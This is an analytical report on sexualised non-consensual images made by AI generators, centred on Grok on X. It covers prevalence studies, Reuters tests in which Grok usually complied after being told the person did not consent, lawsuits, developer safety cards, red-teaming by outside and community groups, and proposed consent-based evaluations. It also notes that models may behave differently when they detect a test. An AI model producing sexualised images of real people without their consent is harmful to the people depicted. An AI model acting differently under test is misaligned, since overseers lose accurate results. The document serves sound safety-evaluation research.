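An open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, then checked whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for NSII and whether Grok's picture met the request. It flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, so more than two in five were false alarms. The team used a single reviewer so that fewer people had to look at disturbing images.

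Three researchers had first labelled 200 conversations independently to check the model. The model missed very few of the cases they identified. The researchers' agreement with each other was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They differed over whether some pictures were intimate and whether some showed a real person.

The researchers had no direct evidence of consent, so they used the wording of the request as a proxy. Of the 1,526 confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 and referred to someone else in 1,469. The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the image conversations, or 2.94% without the 57. Both figures may include errors, because a user may falsely claim to be the person pictured or may have permission from a friend who is.

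This 3% measures how much of Grok's public image-making was abusive. It is not the rate at which Grok complied with requests for NSII, because the researchers examined only conversations in which Grok had made an image, leaving out every request that it ignored or refused in words. Reuters' ten-minute count is better evidence of compliance, but it covers only requests for bikinis at the height of the surge.

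The most common requests were to make clothing more revealing (60% of the confirmed conversations), to put the person in a sexualised outfit (54%) and to remove clothing or show more skin (42%). Users asked for a different pose or camera angle in one in five conversations, and for at least two kinds of change in three-quarters. They sometimes attached a picture of a costume for Grok to transfer to the person. They asked for swimwear in only 5% of conversations, perhaps because X's restriction had singled out bikinis.

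About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The AI model classed 25% of them as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These last figures are uncertain because the model's labels for public roles were correct in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals may be higher, since the model may have put some of them in other categories. But it could also have labelled little-known content creators as private individuals, which would make the true share lower. Musk was among the public figures whom users targeted most often.

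A small group of users made most of the images. The confirmed cases came from 839 people, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for a picture. The 170 who had made more than one such request accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. By then X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, so it presumably had payment details for many of these people and could have suspended them.

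The researchers can't say whether X's restrictions worked, because they have no comparable data from before January. They also did not see private use of Grok, deleted conversations, or what happened to the pictures after Grok posted them.

### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers tried to measure the surge itself and came up with very different figures.

| Estimate | Period | What counted | Result |
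|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Bloomberg | Early January | "Undressed" images | Thousands per hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of 4.6 million images, or 3 million |
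| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly asked for NSII and Grok made it | About 3% of 50,041 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images. According to Red Hot Cyber, the CCDH used an OpenAI model to assess whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person looked. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised. The CCDH extrapolated from the sample to all 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

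Conger and colleagues got a lower figure mainly because they counted only women and were deliberately cautious. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud did not extrapolate. Most of Bouchaud's sample period came before Musk's post, so the high share suggests that people were already using Grok in this way before the surge.

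Bloomberg's hourly figure apparently comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images. Indicator describes this as the total for 24 hours, whereas Bloomberg's headline says thousands per hour. The hourly figure is much more plausible, since Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at over 8,000 an hour and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the CCDH's at 190 a minute, or more than 11,000 an hour.

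The fall from 65% to 3% exaggerates the improvement on X because the two studies counted different things. The CCDH counted any picture of a person in revealing clothing, including swimwear, and did not say how many of the people had consented, according to an AFP report on LexisNexis. Its count would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini as well as the pictures of Yukari. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations instead of pictures, and only those in which the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image. AI Forensics' estimates, which fell from about half to under 10%, are a better measure of the change because the same group made both.

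None of these estimates gives the number of people depicted, which could be far lower than the number of images.

### When users said the person had not consented

In January, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in Britain and America, tested whether Grok would sexualise someone after a user said the person did not consent. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other, pretended the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had suffered abuse. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) on 3 February.

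The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images in 29 of 43 attempts. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything in between, and the drop from 82% to 67% could well be due to chance because the samples were small.

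Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. Its other failures to comply included generic error messages, no answer, and pictures of a different person who appeared to be invented. A picture of someone else protects the person in the photo, but a test that recorded only whether Grok returned a sexualised picture would count it as a failure of the safeguard.

The reporters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce images, usually with a warning about consent.

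The people in the photos were taking part in the test, so their lack of consent existed only in the reporters' prompts. This was a good design because it created no new usees and isolated whether Grok acts on what a user says about consent. When OpenAI accepted a user's word that the people in a photo had agreed, it could at least say it had no evidence to the contrary. But the reporters told Grok plainly that the people had not consented, and it usually produced the picture anyway.

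The test shows that a statement of non-consent did not reliably stop Grok. The published results do not show whether such statements made any difference, because they include no comparison in which reporters submitted the same photos and requests but said that the person had agreed, or said nothing about consent. The statements prevented some images if Grok would otherwise have complied every time, but had no effect if it would have complied 82% of the time anyway.

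The rivals' refusals are ambiguous for the same reason. Those systems may have refused because of the warnings, or they may refuse to sexualise any photo of a real person. A general refusal would protect usees better, because hardly anyone who wants to humiliate a colleague will tell the system that the colleague objects.

### What different tests would have found

If xAI had judged the feature by user satisfaction, the surge would have looked like a success. People who asked for pictures were getting many of them, and traffic broke records. Indicator reports that Musk celebrated Grok's growth at the time. The 170 people who kept returning in Fontana and colleagues' sample would have looked like loyal customers. The January restrictions might have looked like a fault, because they left some users without the pictures they wanted. The results would not have included Yukari, who had not asked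 Grok for anything.

A test of the pictures alone would have detected the surge. Bouchaud and the CCDH relied on such tests, using a model to estimate how much clothing a person is wearing in an image. This works best for sexualised pictures of children, where consent is irrelevant. For adults, it can't distinguish the 57 conversations in which users may have been asking for pictures of themselves from the 1,469 in which they seem to have been asking for pictures of someone else. The Reuters reporters' pictures would also have looked the same whether or not the colleague had agreed.

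A nudity filter can miss an image that is harmful only because of how it differs from the original. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a complaint by the founder of MuslimGirl.com, who alleges that Grok posted sexualised pictures of her, including some without her hijab. A picture of a bareheaded woman in ordinary clothes would pass the filter. Someone would have to see the original photo and understand what the hijab means to her to recognise what the user had done.

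Finding out how the pictures affected people requires asking those people or following what happened after Grok posted the images. Only this kind of test would show Yukari's shame, the second wave of requests after her protest, and the way X handled complaints. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. If that is true, a company that counted repeat complaints could have concluded that her problem was solved. She also says that the police advised her to make her account private, which would have cut her off from much of her public audience.

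We know about these effects from journalists and lawsuits, because none of the large estimates measured them. Fontana and colleagues say their study does not cover victims' experiences after publication. They cite an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported some images as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

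### Investigations and lawsuits

In early January, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said of Grok's output, "This is illegal. This is appalling" (Fortune, 2026). The Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The investigation was still pending on 3 December, according to Vergnolle, in the week an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect.

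The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related. She also argues that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out built-in services.

In its reports, X also treated child protection mostly as checking ages and controlling what minors can access. These measures protect children who use X but do nothing for a child whose photo somebody else gives to Grok, and who may not have an account.

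Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this case, so the investigation apparently does not cover the more explicit pictures from Grok's own app and website. Ofcom then planned its own audit of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts it controlled. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse. It had not yet issued a provisional finding, but it promised another update before the end of the year.

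In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January to ask how it would prevent such images, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating them. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, in what *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. SpaceX is a defendant because it is now xAI's parent company (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*).

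Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). That claim is about what the companies told the public, so proving it would not by itself establish that they wronged the people in the pictures. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice, which comes closer to addressing that wrong. Neither case has been decided.

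Some of the people depicted have sued. Al-Khatahtbeh filed her complaint on 18 November, and its allegations are unproven. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a proposed class action from August, which alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive pictures that Grok itself made. Women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations brought another proposed class action, and in September a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

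xAI had also tried to make women suing over such pictures reveal their names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in July a judge let them continue under pseudonyms, finding that they had reasonable fears of harm and retaliation. Yukari had protested under her own name, and users responded by asking Grok for worse pictures of her.

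## What tests of image and video generators measure, and whether they should count depicted people

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them publicly. Most generators deliver pictures privately, so outsiders rely largely on what developers publish about their own tests. This usually appears in a system card or model card, a document describing a model's safeguards, limits and test results.

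### What developers report

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers an image generator with two versions, Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI acknowledges that the generator's greater realism could lead to more convincing deepfakes, including sexual images of real people, and describes several safeguards. A language model screens each request before generation. Another model checks the text and any uploaded picture, and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

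OpenAI tested these checks with difficult prompts it wrote to elicit pictures that its policies forbid. An unsafe picture reached the user in 1.09% of attempts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% with the previous generator, but the differences could be due to chance. The other attempts ended in a safe picture or a blocked one.

OpenAI divides the results into nine policy areas, none specifically about real people. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" appear in a footnote to "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards, and requests based on an image. Across "Other" as a whole, Sunburst showed an unsafe picture in 1.64% of attempts and Flare in 1.53%.

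Those percentages fit a set of about 914 prompts, with Sunburst producing an unsafe picture for 15 of them. Anywhere from none to all of those 15 pictures could have shown real people. If only 100 of the prompts concerned real people and those prompts produced all 15 failures, Sunburst would have failed on 15% of them, but OpenAI would still have published an overall failure rate of 1.64%.

The results for sexual content don't settle the matter, because OpenAI does not report how many of those prompts concerned an identifiable person. Sunburst's rate was 0.52%, which fits one unsafe picture from 193 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate for similar requests could be nearly 3%. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the test prompts do not reflect how often people make such requests, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many people users depict.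 OpenAI does not mention consent in the card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that makes and edits videos. In the launch version, from May, Google lists automated tests, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, and ethics reviews before release, but gives no results and does not mention testing how the model handles real people's likenesses. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists an August update to this card and a November card for the model's successor, so Google may since have published more. For Nano Banana 2, an image generator, Google DeepMind names child safety and representation among the subjects of its tests. Representation usually means how a model portrays different groups of people, which has little to do with whether the person depicted consented.

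Google took one precaution that directly protects people in videos. At launch, it restricted Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what a person says in a video while it worked out how to offer this safely. The restriction protects people who have never heard of the product, as did Sora's original ban on photos of people who had not enrolled. Google's restriction would add little to the company's score on a test that rated only finished videos.

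In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast discussion, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles says that developers talk a lot about their safeguards but publish very little about how well they work. When her team interviewed developers, it was often unclear which misuse they were trying to prevent. A safeguard might cover pictures made in the developer's own app but not those made through its API or with code that a chatbot wrote for the user.

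### What an outside test found

The nonprofit AI Forensics tested image-editing tools on Hugging Face, where users had moved many of Civitai's models of real people. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the researchers gave each of the most popular tools as of 25 June 2026 an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same woman topless. Seven of the top nine tools produced the image.

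This test used one picture and one prompt. It shows that the seven models would undress someone on request, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate for any of them. It involved no real person's likeness, because the researchers wanted to avoid harming anyone.

AI Forensics put its own image-editing tool on Hugging Face and recorded what people asked it to do, without generating any pictures. *Unmoderated by Design* reports that 73% of the requests were sexual and that 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, or about six in ten of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% and minors in 6.7%. A developer can't learn whom users want to target from test prompts it writes itself. But these percentages are shares of requests, so a few persistent users may have strongly affected them, and they don't measure how many different people users wanted to target.

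### What evaluation frameworks recommended

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) wrote *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* as a common guide for developers and auditors. They separated what people can test in a model on its own from what they can study only once it is in use. For the model on its own, they listed seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental costs.

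"Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society" lists non-consensual intimate imagery under "cultural values and sensitive content", beside hate speech and threats. It says such content can "inflict harm upon viewers who are targeted", but a woman may never see the fake nude that a stranger generates of her. The image tests it suggests in this category examine how models portray different regions, whether pictures offend people in different cultures, and whether a model has hidden triggers for harmful content. A generator could do well on all of these tests and still produce nude images of real people without their consent.

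Solaiman and colleagues also describe a framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), which adds human interaction and systemic impact to tests of what a system can do. Usees are easy to overlook here. They are not part of "human interaction" if that means what happens between the system and its user, and one depicted woman's humiliation is too small to register as an effect on society. An assessor who thought of her could still include her at either level.

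A year later, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, complained that existing evaluations tended to cover only the model. They also wanted access to AI assistants to take account of "users and non-users". OpenAI's test partly addresses the first point, since it covers the filters as well as the model, but it assesses only the picture and not what happens to the person in it.

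The lack of data extends beyond individual products. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are "remains limited".

### Intimate imagery as a separate kind of harm

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-generated intimate imagery is a distinct harm that deepfake research has neglected. They separate the harm a fake picture does to viewers it deceives from the harm it does to the person whose likeness it uses without consent, though a fake video of a politician can do both.

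This distinction matters because most technical defences, like many of those in the NIST report, help viewers judge whether a picture is real. If a platform labels a sexual deepfake but leaves it online, the label may even protect the uploader, who has followed the disclosure rule. Detection can also hurt people in leaked intimate pictures that are real. A woman in such a picture may be able to claim that it is fake, but not after a detector has identified it as real.

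Qiwei and colleagues searched for papers from 2020 to 2025 on defences against deepfakes and read 39 of the most cited. Thirty-four did not mention intimate imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none presented a defence designed for it.

This is good evidence about well-known research on detecting fakes, but weaker evidence about research on image abuse as a whole. The search terms included "detection", "forensics" and "watermark", so they favoured papers on whether a picture is real. Ranking by citations also favours older work. Qiwei and colleagues cite other research on altering photos imperceptibly so that generators can't easily edit them.

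They also exaggerate the scale of the problem when they write that such imagery is "likely accounting for more than half of generative AI usage". They rely partly on Bouchaud's sample of Grok's images, which came from one chatbot over about a week and did not show whether the people depicted had consented. The case for a separate category doesn't depend on this claim, because someone who agrees to a sexual picture is in a very different position from someone who does not, however common each is.

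### The same score for 29,200 people or for five

A hypothetical company receives 1,000,000 requests a day to edit photos of people. Of these, 5,000 are for a sexualised image of someone who has not agreed to it. The system refuses 98% of these 5,000 and fulfils the other 100.

The company could report that 0.01% of all edits violated its rules, or that its safeguards failed on 2% of abusive requests. Both figures are correct, but the first depends heavily on how many harmless edits people make. If that number doubles, the first figure falls to about 0.005% without any benefit to the people whom users sexualise.

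Neither figure measures how many people the 100 images show. Over a year, they could show 29,200 people (80 a day, with nobody appearing on more than one day) or only five (the same people every day).

| | 80 new people each day | The same five people every day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all edits | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Failures on abusive requests | 2% | 2% |
| Images per year | 36,500 | 36,500 |
| People depicted per year | 29,200 | 5 |
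| Average images per person | 1.25 | 7,300 |

The company would need to respond differently to each pattern. If five people each appear in 20 new images a day, it should find the accounts responsible and suspend them, and might block further edits of those people's photos. Those steps would do little for 29,200 people who are each targeted once, by different users. They need safeguards that refuse more of the requests.

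A 98% refusal rate also protects a person less when a user targets them repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64% for 50 attempts. If users aimed the 5,000 daily requests at 100 people, 50 at each, the system would on average depict about 64 of them.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a user can learn from each refusal how to word the next request. A company could also make later attempts less likely to succeed by locking an account after several refusals. A test that sends each prompt once won't detect either effect. Redmiles reports a more informative measure, the number of prompts needed to get a prohibited image. Her team studied whether removing images of children from training data stops a model from producing sexual images of them, and found that removal raised the number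 of prompts needed only from about three to 12.

### Why nobody can see consent in a picture

A woman uploads a photo of herself in office clothes and asks a generator to show her in a bikini, because she is thinking of buying one. A colleague uploads the same photo and types the same request. The two pictures may be identical, but she consented only to the first.

Software that examines only the photo, the request and the result has to treat these two requests alike. Better image recognition won't help, because there is no difference in the images to recognise. The developer can only decide which mistake is worse. Let q be the share of such requests that have the consent of the person depicted, b the benefit of fulfilling one of them, and h the harm of fulfilling one without consent. If the developer can't tell them apart, it should refuse them all when

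(1 − q) × h > q × b

Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok gives a rough idea of q for explicit requests on X. Users claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 of 1,526 cases, or about 4%. If those claims were true and nobody else had consented, refusing every such request would be right unless a consented picture did about 26 times as much good as an unauthorised one did harm, and hardly anyone would think it did that much good.

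Counting every nude as a failure is harder to justify where more people consent. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, including sex workers. Three said they had intentionally made intimate imagery of people without their consent. The others gave reasons that included sexual exploration, art, technical curiosity and income. Much of what they make may show no real person, and a test that fails every nude would encourage developers to block it along with the abuse.

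A system needs information from outside the picture to distinguish the woman from her colleague. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reports that Google, much as Sora did, requires people to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before it creates an avatar of them. The system also needs a record of the permissions people gave.

### A test that changes only consent

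To find out whether consent affects how a system responds, testers should send it pairs of requests that are identical except for consent. The Reuters test of Grok did not include this comparison.

Testers should also separate what the user claims about consent from what the depicted person has agreed to. A volunteer could enrol with the system and switch a permission on or off between two otherwise identical requests. The tester, acting as the user, would make different claims about whether the volunteer had given permission. The table gives made-up results for four systems, as the percentage of requests for sexualised edits that each would fulfil.

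| System | Consent on record; user claims consent | No consent on record; user claims consent | No consent on record; user admits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores consent | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Relies on the user's claim | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| Checks the record | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Refuses all such edits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If testers tried only requests in which the user admits there is no consent, a system that relies on the user's claim would look as safe as one that checks the record of consent. But anyone who wants to abuse the first system can lie, so the most important case to test is one where the user falsely claims consent.

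A system that refuses every request protects people as well as one that checks a record of who has consented, and it needs no recordings of anyone's face. However, it also refuses to depict people who have agreed. Many companies would reasonably accept that for nude pictures, but refusing edits that put someone in a different coat would make the product useless.

OpenAI already uses a suitable statistical method, the McNemar test, to compare two models on the same prompts. The test ignores pairs with the same outcome and checks whether the remaining pairs favor one side more often than chance would explain. Suppose testers send 200 pairs of requests, each with one request that has the depicted person's consent and one that doesn't. The system makes only the picture with consent in 30 pairs, makes only the picture without consent in 5, and treats both requests alike in the other 165. A split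 of 30 to 5 would almost never arise by chance, so the testers could conclude that consent made a difference.

That would still leave some people unprotected. If the system also made both pictures in 20 of the 165 pairs, it would have fulfilled 25 of the 200 requests without consent, or 12.5%. Testers should report this percentage as well as the difference, and should reword and repeat each refused request to see how many attempts it takes before the system makes the picture.

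### Volunteers and invented faces

Testers must not create new usees to count failures. Adult volunteers can agree to the test, as the Reuters reporters did, but they may find the results upsetting, and any pictures that leak will show their real faces. A developer can reduce these risks by recording whether its system would have released a picture and then deleting the picture before anyone sees it. Outside testers usually can't do this, and may have to limit themselves to milder requests. The law also restricts what they may create, especially pictures of children.

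Testers can use an AI-generated face so that nobody has to take that risk. Redmiles says her team usually tests undressing tools with a generated picture whose face is covered, and checks that nobody could identify a real person from it. The check is sensible because a model can accidentally produce a real person's likeness.

Tests that use invented faces can't show whether a system recognises a celebrity, and nobody can truthfully record a consent video for a person who doesn't exist. A filter may also respond differently to a generated face than to an ordinary photograph, because the two differ in fine detail. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An image generator that treated obviously artificial faces more leniently or more strictly than real ones would give testers similarly misleading results.

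Testers could use harmless requests to check whether a system treats real and generated faces alike. They might ask for the same change of clothes or background in 200 photos of volunteers and 200 generated portraits. If the system refused requests for both groups equally often, generated faces would be more credible stand-ins for real ones in the sexual tests, though the system might still treat the two differently when a request is sexual.

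The test also has to check whether the picture still looks like the person, since Grok sometimes returned a picture of somebody else. Mink and colleagues point out that no technical specification defines when a generated person is identifiable. Face recognition software may be unreliable for this, since according to Redmiles there has been hardly any research on how well it works on generated images.

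Redmiles and her team borrow a task from psychology in which people see a face and try to name the person. The result depends on who is looking, since a volunteer's sister may recognise her in a picture that a stranger could not connect with her. For many usees, being recognised by someone they know matters more, so testers could show acquaintances only the face from each picture, mixed with strangers' faces, and report how many recognised it.

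### Should assessments count usees?

Assessments should take usees into account both before and after release. Tests before release should include consent as a condition, as in the paired requests. These tests can't show how many people will be depicted, because users have not yet chosen anyone. After release, companies should estimate how many people their users depict without consent, at least in sexual and other seriously harmful pictures. Waiting for complaints is not enough, because people who don't know about a picture can't complain.

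The term "affected stakeholders" already includes depicted people, and an assessor who lists them separately under that heading doesn't need the word "usee". Reporting a separate figure for them matters more than what they are called, because in practice a broad heading can hide them. If a platform labels all its sexual deepfakes as AI-generated, fewer viewers are deceived, but the women in the pictures are no better off. An assessor who gives all affected people a single combined score would still record an improvement. The "Other" category in OpenAI's results hides depicted people in the same way.

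A harm assessment can measure how a system's design affects the number of abusive pictures without assigning all the blame for them. Developers might say that the wrong is the user's and not the system's, and the user is responsible, often more than anyone else. But in the worked example, a system that refused 99.8% of abusive requests instead of 98% would make ten pictures a day instead of 100. The users and their intentions are the same, so the difference of 90 pictures is due to the design.

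Companies can also encourage the behaviour. DiResta, one of the hosts of the podcast with Redmiles, received a notification from Meta AI suggesting that she create content of other people by tagging their Instagram accounts. The feature started from people's public photos. DiResta recalls that Meta withdrew it after a creators' guild complained. A company that made such a suggestion would share responsibility for the resulting picture with the user who accepted it.

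Qiwei and colleagues consider the related objection that misuse is a matter for lawmakers, not machine learning researchers. They answer that law moves too slowly to deal with misuse alone. By the time Britain passed its Online Safety Act, they write, newer generators had already replaced face-swapping as the main way to make sexual deepfakes. It is also hard to write or enforce a good law without knowing how often safeguards fail, which researchers can measure.

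People in the training data are not usees unless someone targets them, so the category would not expand to include all of them, as some might worry. An audit of the dataset is the place to deal with their complaints as data subjects.

Some cases fall between the two. Redmiles describes models trained so heavily on one celebrity that a general prompt can produce someone who looks very like her. Neither the user nor the developer intended to depict her, so she doesn't clearly fit the definition of a usee, yet the result could be a sexual picture of a recognisable person. It would be best to report such accidents separately, because the developer can fix them by changing the model but not by suspending the user.

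The privacy objection is harder to answer, because comparing faces to count people could leave a company with a database of victims' faces. A rough count doesn't require such a database. When a user edits a photo, the company already has the original, so it doesn't have to recognise a generated face. It could group similar faces within one user's flagged uploads, record the number of groups, and delete the face data without learning any names. If one account sexualised three women and another sexualised two, the total would be five, even if both had targeted the same woman and the true number was four. If the software grouped the faces correctly, the total would therefore be an upper limit on the number of people.

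That limit could be far too high when thousands of accounts target the same celebrity, but it would usually show whether users were depicting a handful of people or tens of thousands. The company could also handle less face data by applying the method to a random sample of accounts. Even temporary face data is sensitive, and some companies may decide, or be legally required, not to process it. They could still report how many accounts made such pictures and how many different photos those accounts uploaded.

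Satire and news pose a problem for the definition of a usee. A cartoonist doesn't need a minister's permission to caricature the minister, and someone who makes a clearly satirical picture with a generator shouldn't need it either. Yet the minister in that picture is a usee, because the user deliberately depicted the minister without consent. So not every usee is wronged, and a company should not try to reduce the number of usees to zero.

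A test should include requests that the system ought to fulfil without the depicted person's consent, such as an obvious caricature of a head of government, and count a refusal as a mistake. Counts from actual use should list sexual pictures, deceptive pictures and satire separately. People will disagree about some cases, such as a sexual caricature of a politician. Companies should publish the rule they used to decide which pictures to count, so that others can see what a low number leaves out.

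"Usee" describes a person's position in one use of a technology, not how they respond to it. The word can make people sound passive, but Yukari protested publicly within days, and some of the other people Grok depicted have sued X's owners. Few people would want a company to call them usees, though. In a letter to someone whose photo a stranger has altered, "the person in the picture" is clearer and kinder.

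## Asking depicted people: participation in design and testing

Before a company writes to tell someone that they have been depicted without their consent, it could ask people who have received such news how to word the letter. It could also ask them which edits to refuse and what a complaint form should contain. Designers call this participation and have practised it for decades, but its methods suit people an organiser can find and invite.

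### People whom nobody can invite

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Those workers were future users, and their employers knew who they were. Nobody can list in advance the people whom a generator's users will depict. Many of the people already depicted don't know it, and many who do would rather not tell a stranger.

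*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* reports that 30.9% of the victims in its survey, whose images could be real or fake, had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone. Another 14.3% had told someone without reporting it, and 15.9% preferred not to say. The remaining 39% or so had reported it to an agency, the police or a platform. An organiser who recruited participants only through those bodies would miss most victims, even among people who know what happened to them.

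*Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, argues against looser uses of the term that "to participate, requires knowing that one is participating". Some writers count people as participants when a company collects their social media data to train AI. By the paper's standard, a woman does not participate when a colleague uploads her photo without her knowledge. Organisers who want her point of view have to get it from somebody else.

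### Red teaming by community groups

One approach is to let people outside the AI industry test the systems, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has published a playbook for this. According to Global Teacher Prize's *New UNESCO Playbook Helps Communities Red Team AI for Social Good*, the playbook is for policymakers, educators, civil society groups and other organisations, and it grew out of a red teaming exercise held at UNESCO. Participants test generative AI models for bias, stereotypes and other harms, especially those that could contribute to gender-based violence through technology.

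Such a group can contribute knowledge that a developer's own testers may lack, even if no user has depicted any of its members. A teacher may have heard what pupils ask generators to do to one another's photos. A Muslim women's organisation would probably think to test whether a generator will remove a hijab.

Participants who choose their own prompts can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. A successful attack on an image generator also produces an abusive picture, so participants, like professional testers, need to use volunteers' faces or invented ones.

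The announcement has little detail on what happens to the findings, and it doesn't mention any model that a developer changed because of them. A community group can't make a developer fix anything, so before it starts, it should get the developer to agree on who will receive the results and by when they will reply.

### What victims said about reporting

Researchers interviewing past victims have found more specific faults, though in reporting systems rather than generators. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had tried to report non-consensual intimate imagery to online platforms. They recruited participants through Instagram advertisements, university mailing lists, social media accounts popular with victims, and an advocacy organisation. Five of the 13 had been minors when the abuse happened.

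Platforms' reporting forms often made participants choose one kind of violation. Someone had stolen erotic photos of a participant called P11, set up an Instagram account in P11's name, and used a website to solicit sex from P11's followers. P11 had to decide whether to report this as impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content, and searched online to find out which category was most likely to work.

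Protecting oneself from abuse could make it impossible to report. After P4 repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man on Reddit who was threatening to share nude photos of her, Reddit would not let her report him. On Discord, she deleted messages she couldn't bear to see again, but a report required them as evidence. When she reported someone there who had tried to buy sexual images from her while she was a minor, moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment", which locked her out for several days.

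P8 no longer had copies of the nude photos that somebody had stolen from their Snapchat account. To get links to the photos removed from Google, P8 had to find the photos on the sites that hosted them, take screenshots and submit those with a form. The sites kept putting the photos back, and P8 filled in the form four to six times. A person depicted by a generator never had the picture, so she always has to start by finding it.

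Testing a generator's filters would not reveal these problems. Several look easy to fix. For example, a form could accept more than one category, and a platform could let people report an account they have blocked. Qiwei and colleagues propose design and policy changes but do not report that any platform made them.

The researchers acknowledge an important gap in the sample. Everyone in it had at least begun to report, so people who gave up while looking for the form are mostly missing. The cases described in most detail also involve real photos. The interviews took place between April and August 2025, before a US law required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, so some procedures may have changed.

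### Consultations by companies

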